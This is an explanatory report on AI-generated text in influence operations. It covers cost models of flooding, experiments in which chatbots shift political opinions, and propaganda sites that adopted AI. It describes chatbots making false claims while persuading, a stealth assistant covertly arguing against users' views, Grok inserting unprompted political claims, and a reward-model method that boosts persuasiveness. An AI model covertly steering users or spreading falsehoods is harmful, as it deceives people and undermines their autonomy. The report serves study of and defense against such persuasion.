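# Cheap AI-Generated Text: Persuasion, Flooding and Distraction

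## Persuasion, flooding and distraction: what each means and what cheap text changes

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of existing writing, that produces new text on request. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made such a program available to the general public. Anyone with a phone can now generate a news article, a product review or five hundred differently worded complaints to a city council for almost no money. Propagandists, spammers and advertisers had paid people to write such things for decades, and researchers disagree about what changes when they no longer have to. Some expect machine-written text to change minds. Others expect its volume to make what people are looking for harder to find, or to draw public attention to a subject that suits the sender. A third group doubts that these effects are large,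 because text has no effect unless people see it.

Much of the evidence comes from influence operations, which are organized, deceptive attempts to affect public debate while hiding who is behind them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines these operations by their deception, whether or not the message is true, so a campaign of accurate stories posted by fake local residents still counts. In the paper's account, an operation may try to activate people who already agree with it, persuade people who don't, or distract an audience from something else.

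### Four effects

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A change in what a person believes or intends to do, which researchers measure as a shift in opinion after exposure | A voter reads a string of posts about a candidate's finances and decides to stay at home on election day |
| Flooding | Adding so much material to a channel that people are less likely to find what they want | A resident searches a hashtag for the address of a shelter and gets page after page of casino adverts |
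| Distraction | Moving attention to a chosen topic, whether or not anyone's opinion changes | A country spends a week on an invented story about a minister's villa, and half the posts come from people calling it false |
| False consensus | The impression, created with fake voices, that many people hold an opinion | Forty invented neighbours object to a wind farm under one newspaper article |

One post can do several of these things at once, but showing each takes different evidence. Showing persuasion requires a comparison of opinions, which is hard to get. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study cited by Goldstein and colleagues found that 27% of African Americans believed it. That figure shows how common the belief was two decades later, but not how much of it came from the Soviet campaign rather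 than from the other reasons Black Americans had to distrust government medicine.

Flooding and distraction can both involve a great many worthless posts, but they differ in what the audience has to do. Casino adverts bury the shelter's address even if nobody reads them. People have to read a decoy story for it to work, though they don't have to believe it. According to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Russian operations now usually aim to distract people by changing what they talk about, and rarely try to change their beliefs.

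False consensus is better understood as a means than as an aim. An operator creates it through astroturfing, which means posting under false identities so that an organized campaign looks like the views of ordinary people. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that ran fake social-media accounts, had staff pose as Black Americans and as conservative activists. These invented people may persuade readers who take their cue from what others seem to think, or may discourage those who disagree from speaking. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (Scala, 2026) describes how AI-run personas could do the same by commenting, asking leading questions and reinforcing a group's identity.

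### What became cheap, and what did not

The best-documented saving is in drafting. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) estimates that a human-written post costs about $0.44 on average, based on reported wages at Russian operations of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and reported output of 5 to 25 comments an hour. A short post from the largest commercial models of 2023 cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024. Musser used a higher average of about one cent to allow for operators who would run a model on their own, more expensive equipment. At those costs, an operator who spends $10,000 setting up a model recovers the money after about 23,000 posts.

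Musser expected most operators to keep a person to check the output, so the savings depend on how fast that person works and how many drafts are usable. Suppose a reviewer can check drafts α times as fast as a writer could write them, and a share p of the drafts is usable. Leaving aside the small fee for the model, using it saves money whenever α is greater than 1/p. A reviewer four times as fast as a writer therefore breaks even when one draft in four is usable. In Musser's simulations, the model also had to produce usable drafts about a quarter of the time to save money, and a very reliable model saved at most 70%. The savings are greatest for operators who care least about the quality of each post, such as those who only want to distract, because they can drop the reviewer too and avoid nearly the whole cost of writing.

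Generative AI has reduced the work of translating, varying and replying to messages, as well as drafting them. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) report on workshops they ran for specialists in online harm. Participants said that one prompt now produces disinformation in ten languages, where an operator used to translate into one at a time. Investigators have often caught campaigns by their copied and pasted text, but a model can word the same message differently every time. Kelley and colleagues also describe romance scammers who used to write to a few victims by hand and can now monitor a dashboard of chatbots writing to many more.

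Cheap text does not supply an audience, and for most senders writing was probably never the bottleneck. Musser's estimates cover only the cost of writing, which for some operations is lower than the cost of maintaining fake accounts or finding the right channels. A language model also does not shorten the time it takes to build an account with real followers and years of ordinary posts.

Readers have limited time. In a 1971 essay excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), the economist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He added that recipients bear most of the cost of information, and advised friends to include their reading hours when working out what their newspaper cost them. For machine-written text, at Musser's one cent a post, 9,000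 posts cost the sender about $90, while a person who spent five seconds on each would need twelve and a half hours.

Simon also proposed, as a rule for designing organizations, that a new office or computer system relieves the people around it only if it takes in more information than it gives out. A spam filter meets this condition, but an assistant that turns each incoming letter into a longer memo does not.

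### Two small models

The total effect of persuasion equals the number of people reached times the average effect on each. A message that reaches 1,000,000 people and moves support for a policy by a tenth of a percentage point changes about 1,000 minds, while one that reaches 2,000 people and moves support by five points changes 100. Publishing more posts increases the total only if they reach new readers or if repetition adds to the effect on existing ones. Better arguments, tailoring to the individual and live conversation would raise the average effect, so people who fear persuasion focus on these.

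Investigators can usually estimate reach, the number of real people who see a message, more easily than effect. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations, offered a way of grading it in the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in September 2020. The scale has six categories:

1. The posts stay on one platform, inside the community where the operator planted them.
2. They spread to other communities on that platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading on any.
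3. They spread through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news media repeat the story.
5. A celebrity or other prominent person repeats it.
6. The operation sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

The Breakout Scale tracks how far a story spreads, which reveals little about whether anyone believed it. Clicks and shares have the same weakness. Goldstein and colleagues call them inadequate proxies for influence, and cite a comparison of Twitter users who did and did not interact with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017, which found no substantial effect on political attitudes. The scale also misses flooding, because ten thousand junk posts can make one hashtag useless without ever leaving category one.

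Flooding a channel with fake items makes a reader less likely to see any given genuine one. If a channel holds N genuine items and M fake ones and shows them in random order, a reader who looks at K items sees any given genuine item with probability K/(N+M). For a reader who looks at 20 items in a channel with 1,000 genuine items and no fakes, that probability is 20/1,000, or 2%. Adding 9,000 fakes lowers it to 20/10,000, or 0.2%, and on average only two of the 20 items the reader sees are genuine.

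A filter that stops 95% of the fakes lets only 450 through, and the probability recovers to 20/1,450, about 1.4%. If the filter also deletes one genuine item in twenty, the probability falls only slightly, from 1.38% to 1.36%, because the deletions also leave fewer competing items. The sender can respond by writing more, but it takes 180,000 fakes to get 9,000 past the filter and push the probability back to 0.2%. At Musser's average prices, that many posts would cost about $79,000 from human writers and about $1,800 from a model. Here the fall in the price of writing matters directly, provided that the sender has enough accounts to post them all.

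This arithmetic assumes an unranked display, which few large channels have. Social platforms and search engines rank items by followers, past engagement or some measure of trust. If every genuine item outranks every fake, the probability stays at 2% however many fakes arrive. If a genuine item is only ten times as likely as a fake to fill a place on the screen, 9,000 fakes reduce it to about 1%. Ranking can also help the sender. An operator who gets 20 fakes to the top of the page, say through accounts that promote one another's posts, reduces the probability to zero without a flood. This is easiest in a data void, a search query for which little reliable material exists.

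### Three positions

Worries about persuasion began early. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and held back the full version for most of that year, citing the risk of misleading news articles and of fake social-media content at scale. Four years later, Goldstein and colleagues set out the worry most fully. They argued that propagandists often write badly for foreign audiences because they don't know the idiom and culture, and that a language model can fix this. It can also tailor a message to its reader or argue one-to-one through a chatbot, which no troll farm could afford to do for everyone. They pointed to surveys in which respondents rated machine-written articles as credible as real news. Those ratings are evidence of quality but do not show that the articles changed anyone's opinion. Goldstein and colleagues called their forecast speculative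 and also worried about scale and distraction, so they belong to the persuasion camp only by emphasis.

Newer support comes from experiments, discussed in *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026), in which conversations with chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Covert campaigns outside experiments may not have a similar effect. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

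People who fear flooding start from the premise that attention is scarce. The law professor Tim Wu, in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, argues that American free-speech law assumed that few people would bother to speak in public, that listeners had time to hear them, and that the threat came from governments punishing speakers. Speech is now abundant, so a censor can target listeners' attention instead of punishing speakers, drowning out unwelcome speech with fake news, paid commenters and bots. Governments have a practical reason to prefer this to arresting critics, since an arrest can draw attention to a critic who was obscure. Wu relies on a study of China's paid government commenters, who mostly changed the subject instead of arguing. Courts may strike down laws against flooding because the flood itself consists of speech.

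Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had already named the tactic the "firehose of falsehood" in 2016. They used the term for Russian propaganda that was fast, repetitive and spread through many channels, with no regard for truth or consistency. They argued that volume helps persuade, because a claim is more convincing when it arrives from many sources, and that it also leaves the audience less attention for competing messages.

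Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues held workshops with 43 people who work on child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Participants described cheap content "flooding the zone" and review systems that could not keep up. One child-safety expert said that reports and material to assess were growing by as much as a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. These are invited experts' impressions, not counts, but they do show that a flood can overwhelm the staff who must sort the material before it reaches any reader.

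Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reject both fears, at least for wealthy democracies. They argue that a larger supply of misinformation matters only if people want more than they can already get, and misinformation is already abundant, free and mostly ignored. A small, very active minority consumes most of it because they seek it out. Higher-quality misinformation would change little, since most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. To shift the balance toward misleading content, AI would have to raise its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content. Cheaper writing would not remove the main obstacle to personalized misinformation, which is the cost of reaching people.

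After the 2024 elections, two of the three, Simon and Altay, returned to the question in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and found that generative AI had not had the large effects many had predicted. On persuasion, they cite, among much other evidence, a campaign that showed about 1.7 million American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal impact. In terms of the first model, repetition on that scale barely raised the average effect. Adverts are not interactive, though, so the result bears less on chatbots. Simon and Altay accept that conversation with a model can change opinions, but argue that bringing people into the conversation still costs more than ordinary campaigning.

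Simon and Altay answer the flooding argument by saying that people go to a few sources they trust, which have reputations to protect, rather than drawing items at random. This is consistent with a field experiment among readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, reported by Campante, Durante and colleagues in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. Warning readers about AI-generated images lowered their trust in news, including in the newspaper itself, but raised daily visits to its digital content by 2.5%. After five months, the warned readers were also more likely to have kept their subscriptions, but these were people who already had a trusted newspaper to turn to. Simon and Altay concede that flooding is a concern where people are very unsure whom to trust or cannot control what reaches them, and that AI content could have a stronger impact in data voids, where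 little reliable information is available.

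## Experiments in which chatbots try to change people's minds

Adverts and covert posts reach many people at once, but they cannot answer objections as a chatbot can. Researchers have tested how much this matters in randomized experiments on more than a hundred thousand people. In these experiments, recent chatbots changed political opinions more than campaign adverts did, and more than people who argue for a living did. These results are the strongest case for treating persuasion as the main danger of machine-written text.

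An early experiment tested articles instead of conversations. Josh Goldstein, lead author of the 2023 forecast, ran it with different colleagues for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Some respondents read real propaganda articles, and others read articles that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had written on the same topics. Among people who read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandist's claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. The model could therefore replace a human propagandist with little loss of persuasiveness. *Generative propaganda* describes a similar survey test on articles from DCWeekly, a working propaganda site.

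### How far conversations moved opinion

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated a statement about UK politics from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. The effect, measured as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group who had no persuasive conversation, was 11.8 points for a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

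Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word message from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, moved readers by 6.9 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more than the message did.

Many people have no firm view on a housing or transport policy, so those opinions may be easy to shift. In *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested a harder case, opinions of presidential candidates. They recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or for Kamala Harris, according to Nature Asia's press summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that after about six minutes with the pro-Trump chatbot, Harris voters had moved almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale. Trump voters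 who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved roughly ten points toward the candidate they liked less.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these figures with the effect of political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. That comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage because Lin and colleagues' scale mostly measures how warmly people felt about the other side's candidate, and few participants changed how they planned to vote.

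Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether personal data make GPT-4 more persuasive. They put 900 people into short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person, on topics such as school uniforms. Participants argued an assigned side, whether or not they believed in it. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a human without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

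The original article also reported that the informed GPT-4 had significantly outperformed the uninformed one. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The correct p-value was 0.07. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with a short profile outperformed ordinary people, but it doesn't establish that the profile was the reason.

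Expert persuaders are a harder test for AI than ordinary people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap but left the AI 4.1 points ahead.

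The same researchers then tested behaviour. They hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a chat about something neutral, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and one with the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The canvassers earned £140 an hour, or roughly £23 for each ten-minute conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran their own chatbot for about five cents of computing per conversation. One-to-one argument from a chatbot is nearly free and persuades people better than paid canvassers do. The evidence that it changes opinions is stronger than for any other form of machine-written text.

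### What made some chatbots more persuasive

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Hackenburg and Tappin's group estimated a gain of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

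The researchers also did their own post-training, using 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the one with the highest score. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched or beat the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the leading companies' products therefore would not stop a determined operator with a modest budget.

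The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight prompts, including ones that told the model to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, or simply to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective prompt told it to supply facts and evidence. That prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the prompt that simply told it to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

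Using personal data, the practice that has worried people most, added only 0.43 of a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results and Salvi's correction leave little support for the fear that a chatbot will persuade people because it knows their age and party.

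A correlation between claims and persuasion could have other causes, so the 2026 experiments with debaters tested the link directly. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held one group of chatbots to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limit reduced words, speed and claims together, so it can't isolate claims as the cause, but it does show that the advantage came from volume. AI-generated text helps a persuader by putting more argument into each reply, which is a different benefit from posting more often.

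Telling a chatbot to use many facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the same fact-heavy prompt in an experiment with 12,988 people and found no overall gain. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the persuasive effect dropped from 17.1 points to 12.7.

Chatbots that made more claims also made more false ones. In the 2025 British experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to fact-checks. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using every persuasive feature would move opinion by 15.9 points and get about 30% of its claims wrong. A model told to supply endless facts is "going to run out of good ones," David Rand, who worked on both the British study and Lin's,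 told Science News.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. People gave little sign of noticing the falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot was told to stick to facts.

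### From paid participants to voters

Nearly everyone in these studies was paid to take a survey. Hackenburg and Tappin's participants could collect their fee after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, so the conversations held their interest. But people who sign up to a survey site have already agreed to read and type. When Chen and colleagues instead recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms, people were less willing to engage than the survey-takers, judging by the transcripts.

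The size of an effect also depends on what the control group did. In the GPT-3 study, the control group read nothing on the topic, and in the debater study, it chatted about something apolitical. Salvi's baseline was a debate with another human. An 81% rise in odds and a 12-point shift therefore measure different things and shouldn't be used to rank the two studies. The best comparison with ordinary campaigning comes from Chen, Kalla and Le. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and a video advert raised it by 13.5. The researchers planned the same test for the minimum wage, but the advert displayed as a blank page, so they used an estimate from their 2025 work, adjusted for a different sample.

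None of these control groups resembles an election. Participants hear one advocate and then answer the question immediately. In a campaign they would hear the other side's reply within the day, possibly from another chatbot.

Finally, the effects fade. Four studies went back to their participants:

| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of the immediate effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
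| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), UK issues | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), UK issues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The change in donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A shift of two points most of a year after one chat is still remarkable, and it suggests that participants were not just being polite to the researchers. But to keep the other eleven points, a campaign would have to repeat the conversation near polling day.

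### What it costs to persuade one voter

Most of these experiments measure only the effect on people who have already been brought into a conversation. Chen and colleagues also put a price on bringing them there, using

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting change in the probability that this person supports the policy.

The researchers took their estimate of the lasting change from their own experiment on immigration. In it, a chatbot and a persuasive video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that increase remained a month later.

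For video adverts, campaign staff quoted $50 per 1,000 views, or five cents a view. Because viewers outside a survey look away, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but to be conservative they used the lowest, 1%. That reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, giving an estimated cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100, per persuaded voter.

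The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to chatbots. Adverts on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations for $199.74, or $3.68 each with computing included. Offering people $1 to chat lowered the cost per conversation to $2.64, and recruiting through the survey site Prolific lowered it to $2.39. Assuming the whole 5-point effect carries over, persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74.

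The chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison applies very different discounts to the two sides. The table applies the same discount to both and leaves the costs per person unchanged.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Video advert | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published result compares the top figure for adverts with the bottom figure for chatbots. On any single row, adverts are about 50 to 75 times more cost-effective, because a view costs five cents and a conversation costs two or three dollars. Using the same discount for both is probably unfair to chatbots, since people who choose to type replies are paying attention. Even so, if adverts keep 14% of their effect, a chatbot would need a lasting shift of 33 points or more to match them. The models of late 2025 and 2026 are more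 persuasive than those Chen and colleagues used, but not by that much. Lowering the cost of recruitment would help chatbots far more than improving the models.

The number of people who talk to a chatbot also limits how many votes it can win. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advert, 73 had a conversation of at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advert to half of all American adults would gain 57,000 votes. They estimate that a month of YouTube adverts would gain 21,000, even with the 1% discount.

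### Assistants that already have an audience

Unlike the persuaders discussed so far, the company behind a popular assistant doesn't have to go out and find people. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, who come by choice for help with things like recipes and spreadsheets. Whoever writes the assistant's instructions can reach them at no extra cost. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that equal access to persuasive AI would not solve this problem, because the suppliers would still decide which positions their models will argue for.

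In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence opinion would presumably be more subtle. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effects of subtler persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

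Researchers built a working assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for eight weeks. A control group kept the normal assistant. A stealth group got an assistant that argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group kept the normal assistant and had a single, openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

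Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single chat in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate includes zero.

The assistant rarely got a chance to argue. After five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the argument. Lack of opportunity wasn't the whole explanation, though, because participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Brief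 asides seem to be a weak form of argument. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat.

People in the stealth group also rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, although they did not send detectably fewer messages. A company whose assistant argued harder would be easier to detect.

This is the best evidence available on the question, and it weakens the case for persuasion as the main threat but doesn't rule it out. If an assistant had 50 million voters among its users, a shift of 1 point would be 500,000 people, more than twenty times Chen and colleagues' estimate for a month of YouTube adverts, and the company would have spent nothing on reaching them. The true effect could also be zero. People should be easier to persuade about basic income than about most topics, since few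 Americans hold firm views on it, and Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects in a prominent election. On the other hand, they changed only the assistant's written instructions. They didn't post-train it to persuade or feed it slanted sources, as outsiders can do by planting stories for chatbots to repeat.

People may also start asking assistants about politics more often, though they seldom do now. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its assistant Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

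### Defenses against persuasion

Persuasion was much more closely related to the number of claims a chatbot made than to their falsity, so a developer should be able to remove errors without making the chatbot less persuasive. The British experiments support this. Training models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. The researchers were trying to increase persuasion, so the gain in accuracy was a side effect. Accuracy training is a limited remedy, because a chatbot that says only true things can still choose which ones to mention, and nobody can require accuracy of an operator who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

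Telling people that they are talking to a machine has almost no effect on how persuasive it is once the conversation has begun. Chen and colleagues had some of their chatbots claim to be human and others admit to being AI, and the two were equally persuasive, immediately and five weeks later. In Salvi's debates, participants who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more, though they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. A label might still put some people off starting a conversation, but that wouldn't show up in experiments that assign people to a chatbot.

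**Prebunking** means warning people about a manipulative technique before they encounter it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this on 3,208 Americans who were about to talk with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident, that people can instruct them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48%. Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue added no detectable benefit. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

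Half of the effect remained despite the warning, and Lin's participants also changed their views even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions right after the chat, so how long the protection lasts is unknown. They also did not test whether the warning makes people resist a chatbot that is correcting a false belief. A covert operator won't warn people, so the warning would have to come from schools, platforms or the assistants' makers, well before the conversation.

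**Audits of assistants.** A company can hide its assistant's instructions but not its replies, so Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions and watch for answers that turn political. Their own data suggest that this is feasible. Their stealth assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, so an auditor who held 1,000 similar conversations would expect to see it about 34 times and could compare that with the count from an earlier version. Steering users toward the left or right in general would leave traces across many more topics. No one in these studies has run such an audit, and it would be harder with an assistant that remembers its users and answers each of them differently. It would also miss private chatbots, though those cost two or three dollars per conversation to start.

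## What happened when propaganda operations adopted AI

Propaganda operations have mostly used AI to produce the posts and articles that their staff used to write or copy by hand, rather than to run one-to-one chatbots, which need somebody willing to talk to them. Between 2023 and 2026, several operations clearly increased their output. The one careful before-and-after test found no significant change in how persuasive the material was, and reach depended mostly on whether the operators already had an audience.

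Propagandists could produce a great deal without AI if they hired enough people. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes the Internet Research Agency around the 2016 US election. A team of 400 put out almost 1,000 items a week at the peak, through 470 pages, accounts and groups, and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. An AI-assisted operation can now match that output with a handful of staff, but reaching as many people is harder.

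### DCWeekly before and after the switch

DCWeekly.org looked like an American news site, with a professional layout and constant updates, but its journalists did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation now usually called Storm-1516. The operation used the site mainly for narrative laundering, which means planting an invented story and passing it through intermediaries until its origin is hidden. It also published thousands of ordinary articles to make the site look real.

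Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, in *Generative propaganda* (2025), used this site to measure what AI changes in a working operation. They had downloaded a nearly complete record of its articles before the exposure, and analyzed the 22,889 published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September 2023, they could trace every story to another website, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text word for word and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. From that date the wording was new, but the stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article that another outlet had published the same day. One story from 20 September contained a leftover sentence naming OpenAI's GPT-3 as its author.

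After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. The researchers excluded the two months just before the switch, when output had slumped, to avoid exaggerating the gain. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as staffing.

The gain probably came from having more usable source material. Cheaper writing is a less likely explanation, because copying and pasting an article was already almost free. Before AI, the operators needed articles that were already in English and had the right slant, which limited them to a few partisan sites. With a model, they could take a Fox News report or a story from Russian state media and rewrite it in English with the slant added. Notes that the model left in some articles mention instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favor Republicans.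 Other leftovers show that the operators also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to choose which ones to rewrite.

The range of topics seems to have widened too, though the main measure of this is weak. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each article's content was divided among 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that division, which is low when an article sticks to one topic and high when it covers many. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, which doesn't necessarily mean the site covered more subjects. A separate classifier found much more about guns and crime in October than in June, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

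To test persuasiveness, the researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible the site seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the baseline. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, and ratings of the site's credibility were almost identical. AI therefore gave the operators more articles that were about as persuasive as before. Participants were paid to read the articles, and the study has no figures for how many people read the site.

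### Output and audience in the companies' 2026 reports

The companies that sell AI models have published most of the evidence since then, because they can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covered several influence operations in February. OpenAI described two more in June in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and another in August in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered nine cases in September. Both companies grade operations on the Breakout Scale, where a higher category means wider spread.

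| Case | What the operators made with AI | Audience the company found | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish Food (OpenAI, February) | Posts and comments for the Russian "Rybar" network | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | Top of 3 |
| Trolling Stone (OpenAI, February) | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on Facebook, some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
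| No Bell (OpenAI, February) | Pro-Russian commentary about African politics | About 3,000 followers at most, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs (OpenAI, June) | English comments and cartoons from China about electricity prices and tariffs | Little or none | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (OpenAI, August) | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | Few views, though linked Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
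| GTG-54002 (Anthropic, September) | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Little observable engagement | 2 |
| GTG-04001 (Anthropic, September) | Scripts and posts for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 |

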